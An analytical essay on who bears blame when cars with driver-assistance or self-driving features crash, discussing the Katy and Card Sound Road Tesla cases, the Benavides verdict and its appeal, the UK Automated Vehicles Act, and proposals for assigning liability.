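ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports from court records that the accelerator was down for about the last six seconds, that Butler never touched the brake, and that investigators found nothing mechanically wrong with the car. He had used Full Self-Driving on several deliveries before the crash without trouble. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, which they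 still have to prove.

The company blamed Butler almost at once, and it was right about the pedal. The software did not make the car do 73 on a residential street. Someone who had just read Elish might still have taken this for a typical moral crumple zone, because the company had a reputation to protect and the police arrested him less than two weeks later. But people who took Butler's side because companies tend to blame drivers would have believed a story that the car's data contradicted. A driver has his own reasons to blame the machine, and he can easily say after a crash that the car was on Autopilot.

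Another crash near Houston, in April 2021, had already shown that early reports can exaggerate the automation's role. The police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, which made the crash look like an Autopilot failure. But Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that home security footage showed the owner getting into that seat. The NTSB also found that automatic steering was not available on that road.

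The Katy case is better evidence against blaming the software than for blaming Butler. The data show how the pedal moved but not why. If he really was unconscious, he had no more control over his foot than Duff's visitor had when the child ran into him, and blaming him by tracing would require some earlier fault, such as driving when he knew he was ill. Butler denied having felt ill. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. He may have fainted or fallen asleep, or he may have pressed the pedal deliberately because the car was too slow for him. He would deserve very different amounts of blame depending on which of these happened.

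"Overridden" may also suggest too much. Lemann, writing for Marquette Law School, was not certain how Full Self-Driving responds to a pressed accelerator, but he thought the word was probably at least somewhat misleading because much of the system had stayed on in McGee's car. One can also fairly ask a car's designers whether it should obey a fully pressed accelerator as it heads for a house. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

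### What Tesla knows after a crash

Tesla could answer Butler quickly because its cars send it data. A lawyer for Avila's family told ABC News that a feature called a collision snapshot sends data to the company's servers. Tesla did not respond to reporters' requests for comment, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), but Elluswamy posted the speed and the pedal position on X, and both suggested the driver was at fault. A fuller release would have covered what the car's warnings and emergency braking did in those six seconds.

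There is nothing wrong with a company publishing accurate data that clears its product. But if it published such data only when they were favorable, the public would overestimate how often drivers are at fault, even though everything the company published was true. We can't tell from one accurate post about Katy whether Tesla does this.

Outside checks are possible. The police in Katy downloaded the car's data themselves, and the NTSB also recovered data. But few crashes are checked this way. The road-safety regulator NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology in the past decade, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A driver like Ruth, whose crash broke one leg, would probably have to hire a lawyer to find out what her car had recorded.

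### Drivers who were encouraged to rely on the system

Suppose Ruth climbs a ladder because her neighbour says he is holding it, and then he lets go. She chose to climb, and she could have looked down to check. Most of us would still blame her less for the fall than if she had climbed an unsteady ladder on her own, because he had encouraged her to rely on him. We might likewise blame a driver less for a crash if the carmaker had encouraged her to rely on the automation.

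Tesla encouraged its customers to think the car could drive itself. Marquette Law School describes a 2016 video in which viewers read that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car is driving itself. The footage later turned out to be staged. Musk has claimed that Autopilot drives more safely than people do, and has predicted that human intervention would soon make the car less safe. Regulators and car experts complained that the name Full Self-Driving was misleading, and Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to it. A driver who believed Tesla's claims could reasonably have concluded that they didn't really need to watch the road.

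A defender of Tesla can reply that the company also told drivers the opposite. Tesla has said that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). McGee had repeatedly set off his car's warnings for inattention. A driver who hears both messages and believes the more convenient one is partly responsible for the mistake.

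The Washington Legal Foundation rejects the idea that a product can induce recklessness. In 2018, a federal appeals court declined to hold Apple liable on a claim that the iPhone had induced a driver's distraction. In 1967, another declined to hold General Motors liable on a claim that advertising a car's speed had prompted reckless driving. The Foundation argues that if makers were liable for every driver who became less careful, they could be liable for seat belts and airbags too.

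Driver assistance differs from these cases because it does the task that the driver stops attending to. It does that task well nearly all the time, which gives her a reason to think that the road is taken care of, whereas a driver who reads a text knows that her phone is not steering the car. The General Motors case is closer, because the advertising allegedly encouraged the same behaviour that caused the crash. But someone who drives too fast can see his speed on the dial, while someone who trusts Autopilot too much is wrong about what her car will do. A mistake of that kind usually reduces blame, especially when the maker helped to cause it.

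How much a maker's encouragement reduces a driver's blame depends on what the maker encouraged and what the driver did. Nothing in Tesla's advertising suggested flooring the accelerator on a residential street, so it hardly reduces Butler's blame if he was awake. It reduces McGee's a little, though he conceded that driving safely was his job. It would reduce Ruth's more. If her car's maker had shown her relaxed drivers letting the car handle the highway, and the car had then handled it for forty minutes, she had some reason to think a glance at the radio was safe. Her neighbour in the ordinary car had no such reason, because he knew he alone was steering.

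## The view that fault is shared because makers can foresee misuse

A carmaker that encourages drivers to relax gives them part of an excuse. It may also be at fault itself, however careless the driver was. Suppose the maker of Ruth's car has records from a million cars, which show that on one trip in three the driver looks away from the road for two seconds or more. The maker can't know that Ruth will reach for the radio in that work zone, but it can be practically certain that some driver will do something similar. Suppose a chime would halve the number of long glances and cost very little to add. If the maker leaves it out, some people will be hurt unnecessarily. Ruth's carelessness is then a poor defence for the maker, because the purpose of the chime is to protect against such carelessness.

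Foreseeable misuse is wrong use of a product that its maker could have predicted and may have a duty to design against. Predicting the misuse is not enough to put the maker at fault. Anyone who sells kitchen knives can predict that some customers will cut themselves, but a blunt knife is no use in a kitchen. The maker must also have been able to reduce the danger without unreasonable expense or too much harm to the product. For example, if a chime meant to keep drivers watching the road went off whenever they checked their mirrors, they would soon learn to ignore it.

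None of this excuses Ruth. She should have kept her eyes up, and the maker should have added the chime.

### What the law expects of a maker

Both of Florida's tests for a design defect take misuse into account. The consumer-expectation test is based on how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. The risk-utility test depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over *Benavides v. Tesla* in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, noted in her June 2025 order that plaintiffs need to satisfy only the consumer-expectation test. They can therefore win without naming a better design.

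The two tests can give different answers. If engineers don't yet know how to make a car brake for a certain kind of obstacle, there is no reasonable alternative design. Drivers might still expect the car to brake, especially if the maker has told them how well it detects obstacles.

A driver's negligence does not automatically clear the maker, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that the driver's conduct would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to clear the maker. But a maker does not have to choose the safest possible design. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) cited a Florida appeal decision that further limits blame on a maker when the person responsible for the injury intentionally misused the product. The conduct of the driver, George McGee, is hard to classify under this limit because he held down the accelerator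 on purpose but dropped his phone by accident.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

McGee made a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area two or three times a week, with Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of his driving time. On the night of 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that meets another road at a T-junction. He was talking on his phone and pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

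The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about any of them. According to Bloom's order, it displayed two messages. The first, about 66 seconds before the crash, was a warning that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The second was an alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when Autopilot shut itself off. The car was traveling about 91 feet a second, so it had roughly 150 feet left to go. A man feeling around on the floor could have heard a chime, but he was unlikely to see a message on a screen.

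Tesla's strongest evidence came from McGee himself. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He said he had understood before the crash that spotting a stop sign was his job and not the car's. He had driven this road dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had stopped at that sign only because he had pressed the brake.

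The plaintiffs' best facts came from the car's records. Autopilot checked for the driver's hands by measuring the force on the steering wheel. After three warnings it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. But he had found he could end a lockout by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again in two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system had recorded all this, and the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

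These records make the misuse much easier to foresee than in Ruth's case. The maker in her case could predict only that some driver would look away, while Tesla had data showing that this driver did so repeatedly and that the penalty had little effect on him.

### What McGee expected the car to do

McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would not hit a parked car. That belief is compatible with his admission that the driving was his job. Someone can know that his car ignores stop signs and still believe it will brake before it hits something. People often take a risk because they expect a backup to catch their mistakes, as a climber does when she tries a hard move while roped in.

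His testimony deserves some caution, because a driver who has killed someone has an obvious reason to remember trusting the machine. He told the police at the scene that he had been using "cruise control" when he looked down, so he didn't invent that detail for the lawsuit, but he didn't tell them that he had trusted it. He did not believe that Elon Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's commercial. He thought he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one in which Tesla drivers kept their hands off the wheel.

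The consumer-expectation test depends less on what McGee believed than on what an ordinary buyer would have believed. Tesla argues that no ordinary buyer expects a car to do something that no existing car can do. That argument depends on buyers knowing what cars can do. Most of them learn this from the maker, and Musk had said in 2016 that the car's radar would detect almost any large, dense object and the car would start to brake.

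### Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads

The plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Alan Moore and the automation researcher Mary Cummings, argued that three design changes would have made the crash less likely. One was geofencing, which uses the car's location to decide whether a feature can switch on. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider, and the car would steer itself there even though Tesla's manual advised against it.

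Tesla could apparently have prevented this without new hardware. The car could already identify the type of road, since Autopilot normally held it to 45 miles an hour there. Tesla also blocked automatic steering when a seatbelt was unfastened or a door was open, so it did not leave every decision to drivers. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that makers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent its report to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

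Tesla answers that SAE guidance left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system, and that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 offered driver assistance. Only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel and relied on detailed maps, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel and used cameras to follow lane markings. Tesla adds that a geofence would have taken a useful feature away from careful drivers on many roads.

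The comparison with other makers helps Tesla less than the company suggests. It shows that Tesla was not unusually careless, but the Cadillac shows that geofencing was possible, and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Tesla's argument about usefulness is stronger, though it fits poorly with a manual that told drivers not to use the feature on such roads.

### Watching the driver

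The plaintiffs also wanted Tesla to monitor drivers better, with a camera that tracked where they were looking and a week-long lockout. Moore reasoned that if a strikeout had locked McGee out of Autopilot for a week, he would either have been more attentive to keep his access or have been locked out on the night of the crash.

According to Tesla, only four cars used such cameras in 2019, and checking for hands on the wheel was the normal practice. The company also points out that the sensor detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, and offers this as evidence that he was in control of the car. The sensor reading supports the plaintiffs at least as well, because his eyes were on the floor the whole time he was searching and the system could not detect this.

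Tesla replied that a longer lockout would have changed the dates of all the later strikeouts, so nobody could say whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left the jury to decide how much it weakened Moore's opinion. Moore's evidence that long lockouts change behaviour was thin, since what he called an empirical study consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom thought Tesla was in a weak position to object, because it had later introduced a one-week lockout itself.

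The longer lockout best fits the principle of foreseeable misuse among the three changes. Tesla had a record of the misuse, and the remedy was a software change that would have inconvenienced attentive drivers very little.

### Braking for what the car had detected

The last proposal was that a car should sound an alarm or brake when it detects a parked vehicle in its path. The car seems to have detected the Tahoe and still driven into it, which many people would find the most damaging fact in the case.

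Tesla says this misunderstands what "detected" means. The detection came from a "shadow mode" that ran in the background to gather data for future features and could not brake or steer. The emergency braking that worked in 2019, in Teslas and other cars, was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the Tahoe was side-on, off the road and in the dark. According to Tesla, tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 found that none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, so the car would have had to override the driver to brake.

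Bloom replied that a design can be defective because it leaves out a safety feature. That is logically correct, but it doesn't show that this feature was ready for use. Moore could not name a car that would have stopped, and he never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have triggered. Tesla argues that cars built to brake for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for nothing. An audible warning seems a more reasonable demand, because a false alarm is less dangerous than an unnecessary stop. Tesla replies that drivers tune out warnings that are often wrong.

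### Would any of this have prevented the crash?

A maker can be careless without having caused a particular injury. McGee might have dropped his phone and run the stop sign in a car with no automation. Other drivers had done the same at that junction without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Nobody had studied whether drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

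The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. They argued that McGee would have behaved differently if he had been steering. A driver who bends down for several seconds while steering on a dark road at 62 miles an hour is likely to drift out of his lane, and most drivers know it. With Autopilot steering, McGee could look down for longer before anything felt wrong. This argument seems plausible, and the car's records give it some support, since he set off an inattention warning about every ten miles.

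Tesla replies that McGee was reckless rather than complacent, and that extra safeguards do nothing for reckless people. Its own records weaken this argument a little, because they show that he wanted Autopilot enough to pull over and reset it within minutes. The threat of losing it for a week might well have influenced him.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, a total of $129 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett and CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla owes 33% of that total and all of the punitive damages.

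| | Jury's figure | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 (33%) |
| Dillon Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 (33%) |
| All compensation | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages | $200,000,000 | $200,000,000 |
| Total | $329,000,000 | $242,570,000 |

McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million, which Tesla does not have to pay. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

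Punitive damages make up more than 80% of the $243 million Tesla owes, so the total is a poor guide to how the jury divided the fault. Without them, Tesla would have owed about $43 million for the same 33% share of the fault.

### What the split says about moral crumple zones

A moral crumple zone requires that the person had limited control, and McGee had a good deal of it. He had a working brake, he had chosen his own speed, and he had 11 seconds in which he could have seen the junction. Putting two-thirds of the fault on him looks reasonable, and would to many people who think Tesla's design was poor. His share is therefore weak evidence that people blame the nearest human.

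The verdict is better evidence that the pattern can be broken. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and he had admitted nearly everything the company needed to support that argument. The jurors still found fault with decisions that engineers had made years earlier. They punished only Tesla, but this does not show that they thought worse of the company than of McGee, because he was not on trial and they could not punish him.

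That result depended on unusual circumstances. The two victims had done nothing wrong, and their lawyers had the car's records and spent more than four years on the case.

The 33% figure is also rough, since another jury might have chosen 15% or 50% on the same evidence. It does not show which of the proposed changes persuaded the jurors, or whether the lack of warnings mattered more to them. Tesla argues that evidence about Musk, other accidents and the company's handling of the crash data prejudiced the jury. The verdict supports the claim that fault can be shared in a case like this, but it is weak evidence for how to divide it.

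### The judge's rulings and the appeal

Bloom's order of 26 June 2025 narrowed the case before it reached the jury. She threw out the claims that Tesla had built this car wrongly and that it had negligently misled the plaintiffs, who had never relied on anything Tesla said. She also excluded Moore's opinions that Tesla's training was inadequate and that its use of test software was dangerous, because he had not explained the basis for them. The design and warning claims went to trial, along with the request for punitive damages.

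Punitive damages were the most finely balanced issue. In February 2025 a Florida appeal court had refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, reasoning that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the plaintiffs in hers had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had avoided it and that Tesla could have done so too. Tesla says the two cases are materially identical.

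Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla that July and then listed the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), citing Electrek. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

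Punitive damages are limited to three times the compensation. If the court uses the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million, well above the $200 million the jury awarded. Tesla says the court should use only the company's share, $42.57 million, which would lower the limit to about $128 million. That would reduce the punitive damages by about $72 million without changing the division of fault.

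The court could also order a new trial, which would set aside Tesla's 33% share of the fault, or rule that no reasonable jury could have found Autopilot defective. Only the latter would do much to weaken the shared-fault view under Florida law. Even then, the moral argument would still hold if Tesla could have foreseen the misuse and reduced it at little cost.

### The 2026 settlements

Tesla has been settling similar cases that might have let other juries test the same ideas. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a crash on Interstate 680 in California, according to Phoenix (凤凰网). At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, was driving a 2014 Model S on Autopilot at about 70 miles an hour when it hit a fire truck parked across the lane at the scene of an earlier accident. The crash killed him and seriously injured his brother Caleb, the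 passenger. In June 2026 Tesla also settled a suit over a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving.

A settlement is poor evidence of who was at fault. If Tesla thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing $200 million, it could sensibly pay up to $50 million to avoid the trial, even if it was sure the driver was entirely to blame. The terms of the Mendoza settlement are secret, so outsiders can't even use the amount to guess how strong Tesla thought the case was.

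Unlike in *Benavides*, the person supervising the car in the Mendoza case was among the victims, so a trial would have raised the question of how his own fault affected compensation for his injuries. Florida's present law generally gives nothing to an injured driver who bears more than half the fault. California has its own rules, and a jury there might have treated Mendoza quite differently from his brother, who was not supervising the car.

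The obstacle was different too. The fire truck was in the car's lane, so Tesla could not have argued that its emergency braking was never meant for objects off the road. It might still have argued that the system was designed to brake for the rear of a vehicle, not its side. The pedestrian case could have shown whether jurors expect more of the maker, or less of the driver, when the car does more of the driving.

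## The view that responsibility should follow control

Juries that divide fault have to judge everyone's conduct after a crash. Another approach settles much of this in advance by making whoever designed or was running the part of the task that failed responsible for the failure, and a human responsible only for what she could actually control.

On this view, Ruth's crash is mainly the maker's responsibility, because the steering failed and the software was doing the steering. Ruth answers for looking down, but only to the extent that she could have saved the road worker by looking up. She has less to answer for the more of the task the maker took over, whereas the shared-fault view counts her carelessness in full, whatever the maker did. Butler, the driver in Katy, answers for his speed if he was conscious, because he set it with his own foot.

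### When nobody seems to be in control

The principle does not identify a responsible person if nobody controlled the part that failed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would create such cases. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, so Matthias concluded that we cannot hold them responsible for its behavior. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

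This conclusion seems hasty for most car crashes. Suppose Ruth's car learned to steer from millions of miles of video, and no engineer could have predicted that it would follow the old lines in that work zone. The engineers might still have known, when they chose to sell it, that it misreads the lines in one work zone out of 10,000. A man who lets a vicious dog run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but he is still to blame for the bite. Unpredictability is a good excuse only if the maker tested the car carefully and this kind of failure was new. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, although the law could still make the maker pay for a defective product.

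The same crash can produce both a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame, and a moral crumple zone, where the wrong person is blamed. Suppose the failure was new, and Ruth was watching the road but had only half a second to react. Nobody deserves much blame. But the police need to name someone in their report, and Ruth was in the driver's seat. Once they blame her, the crash looks like ordinary careless driving, which hides the gap. A researcher who looked for responsibility gaps in police files would find very few, even if they were common.

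People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a supervisor's lack of fault as proof of a responsibility gap. Those who learn that Ruth could not have reacted may decide that nobody was at fault, even though the maker had a file of complaints about work zones.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to describe the kind of control that would prevent responsibility gaps. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but also applied their account to self-driving cars. The account has two conditions.

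The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Everyone involved with Ruth's car wants it to stay away from road workers. The car follows painted lines, which usually keeps it away from them. In the work zone, the lines lead towards a truck and the car follows them, so it fails the condition.

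The second condition is tracing. *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems* requires designers to make it possible to trace any outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. Ruth's late braking was traced to her own earlier glance, but this kind of tracing can lead to somebody else, such as an engineer.

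Without the requirement of understanding, a carmaker could deliberately create a moral crumple zone and still satisfy the tracing condition by writing in the manual that the driver is responsible for everything. Ruth satisfies the condition only if she had a fair idea of when her car was likely to go wrong, and most owners probably don't know how their cars handle leftover paint.

The account is better as a standard for designers than as a rule for courts. If a car fails both conditions and hurts someone, the designers have done something wrong, but we still need to decide who pays and whether to prosecute anyone.

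### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses part of this problem. It creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, for a person who sits where she could control a car while an authorised self-driving feature is controlling it. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself, so a prosecutor cannot charge her for the car's speeding or running a red light.

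The user-in-charge can keep this protection after the car stops driving itself, which addresses Ruth's problem. Suppose the car steers towards a truck and hands control back one second before impact. The user-in-charge is now the driver, but she is still immune if the car's earlier mistake caused the offence and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in that second.

The user of a self-driving car still has many duties. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), she must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence, be within the alcohol and drug limits, and be able to take over when the car requires it. She need not watch the road, and she may use the car's built-in screen, which turns off when she has to take over, but not her mobile phone. She could also commit a new offence by switching the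 self-driving feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with a sensor hanging off. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.

Her immunity has four exceptions. She loses it if the car issues a proper demand for her to take over and she does not do so in time. She is also responsible for where the car has stopped if she chooses to get out and leave it there, for unpaid tolls, and for using the feature outside its authorised conditions when she knows that someone has deliberately tampered with the equipment.

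A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes general responsibility for ensuring that the car is safe and drives legally. The government can fine the company, order it to correct problems or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Department for Transport adds that the company can also be prosecuted for misleading regulators about safety or disobeying a statutory notice. Neither offence is the same as careless driving, so if a self-driving car kills a pedestrian through driving that would put a human in prison, there may be nobody to convict of a driving offence. This gap in criminal responsibility may be acceptable if the alternative is to convict a passenger.

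Under the Act, the user-in-charge must also prove that she held that role at the time and had not let a demand to take over expire. The evidence will mostly be in the car's records. According to the UK Parliament ministerial statement *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), insurers will need time-stamped data on whether the system was active. A driver accused of a crime needs the same data at least as much, and after the Katy crash Tesla had it first.

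The user-in-charge sections were still not in force in June 2026. Two minor changes, which extended existing offences on tampering and unsuitable parts to software, had taken effect that January. In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026), a minister put full implementation in the second half of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles, and the government cannot authorise any car until they do. BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, expects the statement to reach Parliament in 2027.

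Elsewhere, criminal law has changed less. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, found that the EU had proposals on AI and civil liability, but that its plans did not yet cover criminal liability. A carmaker could promise to pay for any crash that happened while its Level 3 system was driving. That would protect a customer's savings, but a private promise can't stop a prosecutor from charging her.

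### The same crash at Level 2 and Level 3

Suppose Ruth has her crash in Britain after the whole Act is in force. The Act does not use the SAE levels, but a user-in-charge who may have to take over is in much the same position as a Level 3 driver.

If the car is Level 2, Ruth is the driver, and a prosecutor could charge her with a driving offence for looking away from the road. If it is an authorised self-driving car that makes the same mistake without demanding that she take over, she is immune from that charge. The law allowed her to look at the screen, and the company has to explain the steering to the regulator. The road, the paint, the truck and the glance are the same in both cases, and the software could be too.

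| What the car did | Ruth's position under criminal law |
|---|---|
| Level 2: followed the old lines while she looked down | She was the driver and could be prosecuted |
| Self-driving: followed the old lines without a demand to take over | She is immune |
| Self-driving: handed back control one second before impact | She is immune unless she then drove worse than a careful and competent driver |
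| Self-driving: demanded that she take over, and she let the time run out | She is responsible, unless the car failed to deal safely with her not responding |

The exception in the last row matters because the Act requires a car to cope when nobody responds. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, the car must give at least 10 seconds' warning and then bring itself to a safe stop. At 60 miles an hour, Ruth's car would travel 880 feet in that time. If it drove on into the truck, Ruth could point to that failure. She would need to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

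The label also changes what Ruth was told to do, so it may not be absurd that it changes the answer so completely. A Level 2 driver who looks away breaks a rule she knew about, while a user-in-charge who looks at the screen does something the law allows. The difference is fair if the Level 2 driver could have done her job. If nobody could have reacted in time at either level, the law punishes Ruth as a Level 2 driver for a failure it would excuse if she were a user-in-charge.

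### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

The British immunity concerns crimes. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, have proposed rules for who pays damages in the United States. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024), they ask legislatures to create a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A jury could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. Software has no money, so in practice a company would have to pay.

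This would make the road worker's case much simpler. An attentive human would not have followed old paint into a parked truck, so the Computer Driver was negligent. The worker would not need an expert to find the flaw in the software or design a better car. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed two experts and spent much of the case arguing about geofences and lockouts.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a human and a computer share the driving. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose a state statute that would specify when responsibility passes from the computer to the human, and when the human's negligence counts. They worry that companies could otherwise use the complexity of the interaction to avoid responsibility. After almost any crash, a company can find something that the human might have done differently. They argue that leaving the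 matter to courts would be slow and could produce inconsistent answers in different states.

Their rules also cover cars that a human supervises, which the British Act leaves out. It matters whether such a car monitors its driver effectively and whether a reasonable driver would have known she needed to step in. This seems about right for Ruth. She could have seen the truck if she had been looking, which counts against her. But the car relied on her to watch and let her look away without sounding a chime, so her mistake should not fully excuse the car.

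Widen and Koopman see a gap in US criminal law as well. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) gives the examples of an automated car whose speeding is serious enough to be a felony, without any prompt for someone to take over, and one that runs a red light and kills someone. They argue that such cases show existing law is inadequate, although the industry, with mainly civil claims in mind, says it is good enough.

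### Problems with the view

Laws based on this view can leave Level 2 drivers as responsible as they were before. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a supervisor cannot qualify, however much of the driving it does. Although the principle is that people should answer for what they can really control, the Act protects them according to their assigned role, which is easier to check.

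This gives makers a reason to stay at Level 2. A company whose car can handle nearly every trip could apply for authorisation and accept responsibility for the driving, or it could tell customers to keep watching and leave responsibility with them. New British rules on marketing terms for automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The rules should make it harder to sell a Level 2 car as self-driving, but a maker that describes its car honestly can still leave all supervision to the driver.

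Another objection is that people will take less care if they expect somebody else to be held responsible for a crash. This is a weak objection to the British Act, which lets the user-in-charge stop watching but keeps the duties that matter for taking over. It is stronger against any proposal to excuse Level 2 drivers because supervising is hard. Some of them would watch less, and the car still depends on them. But drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because they are in the car. McGee risked both his life and a lawsuit when he reached for his phone. Without evidence, it is hard to say how much less careful drivers would become.

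The view also depends on a clear moment when control changes hands, and real crashes don't always have one. On Card Sound Road, McGee controlled the speed, Autopilot controlled the steering, and the crash happened because neither braked. Assigning responsibility to whoever controlled the part that failed does not settle that case. A jury would probably have to go back to dividing fault by percentage.

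Self-driving cars that require a person to take over are an easier case, but the details are unfinished. The Act requires only that the user-in-charge have long enough to prepare and take control. The UN's draft rules for automated driving set no minimum time and leave each manufacturer to justify its own figure. The British government has left the handover out of its draft safety principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and to other rules. If those rules allow too little time, the user-in-charge will become responsible for a car she is not yet ready to drive, and the Act will have created the kind of position Elish warned about.

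### Paying victims without assigning blame

Much of this argument matters to the road worker only because his compensation depends on it. Under a no-fault scheme, an insurer or a public fund pays an injured person without anyone having to prove carelessness. Suppose again that under Florida's rules Ruth owes him $600,000 and the maker owes $400,000. If Ruth can pay only $100,000, he gets $500,000, possibly after years in court. A fund that covered all his losses would pay him $1,000,000, which could be raised by charging $20 on each of 50,000 cars.

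Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, make a related proposal to identify a single responsible party before any crash happens. The victim would then know whom to claim from, without having to work out whether the human or the software had been driving. One party still bears the liability, so this is not quite a no-fault scheme, but it would spare the victim most of the same trouble.

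Either arrangement would take some pressure off Ruth, since nobody would need to blame her to pay the worker. But a flat charge treats a careful maker and a careless one alike. A scheme could fix this by charging more to makers with worse crash records, but it would need reliable records of which crashes their systems had contributed to.

Lawsuits also bring out facts. The public knows about McGee's 23 strikeouts because the plaintiffs' lawyers had a reason to look for them, and they would have no such reason if a fund paid promptly. The British Act partly fills this gap by creating inspectors to investigate crashes involving authorised self-driving cars. The inspectors can demand information and search premises, and their job is to find causes without establishing blame or liability. They will not normally investigate Level 2 crashes, though, so a fund that paid for Ruth's crash would need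 its own investigators.

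## Whether a person who only watches can step in in time

A fund could pay the road worker without anyone asking whether Ruth had a fair chance to stop the car. But under all four views, blame depends on whether she had that chance.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why supervising automation goes badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching for failures and taking over when one happens. The operator spends nearly all her time watching, which people do badly, and gets almost no practice at taking over. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

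### Why watching is hard

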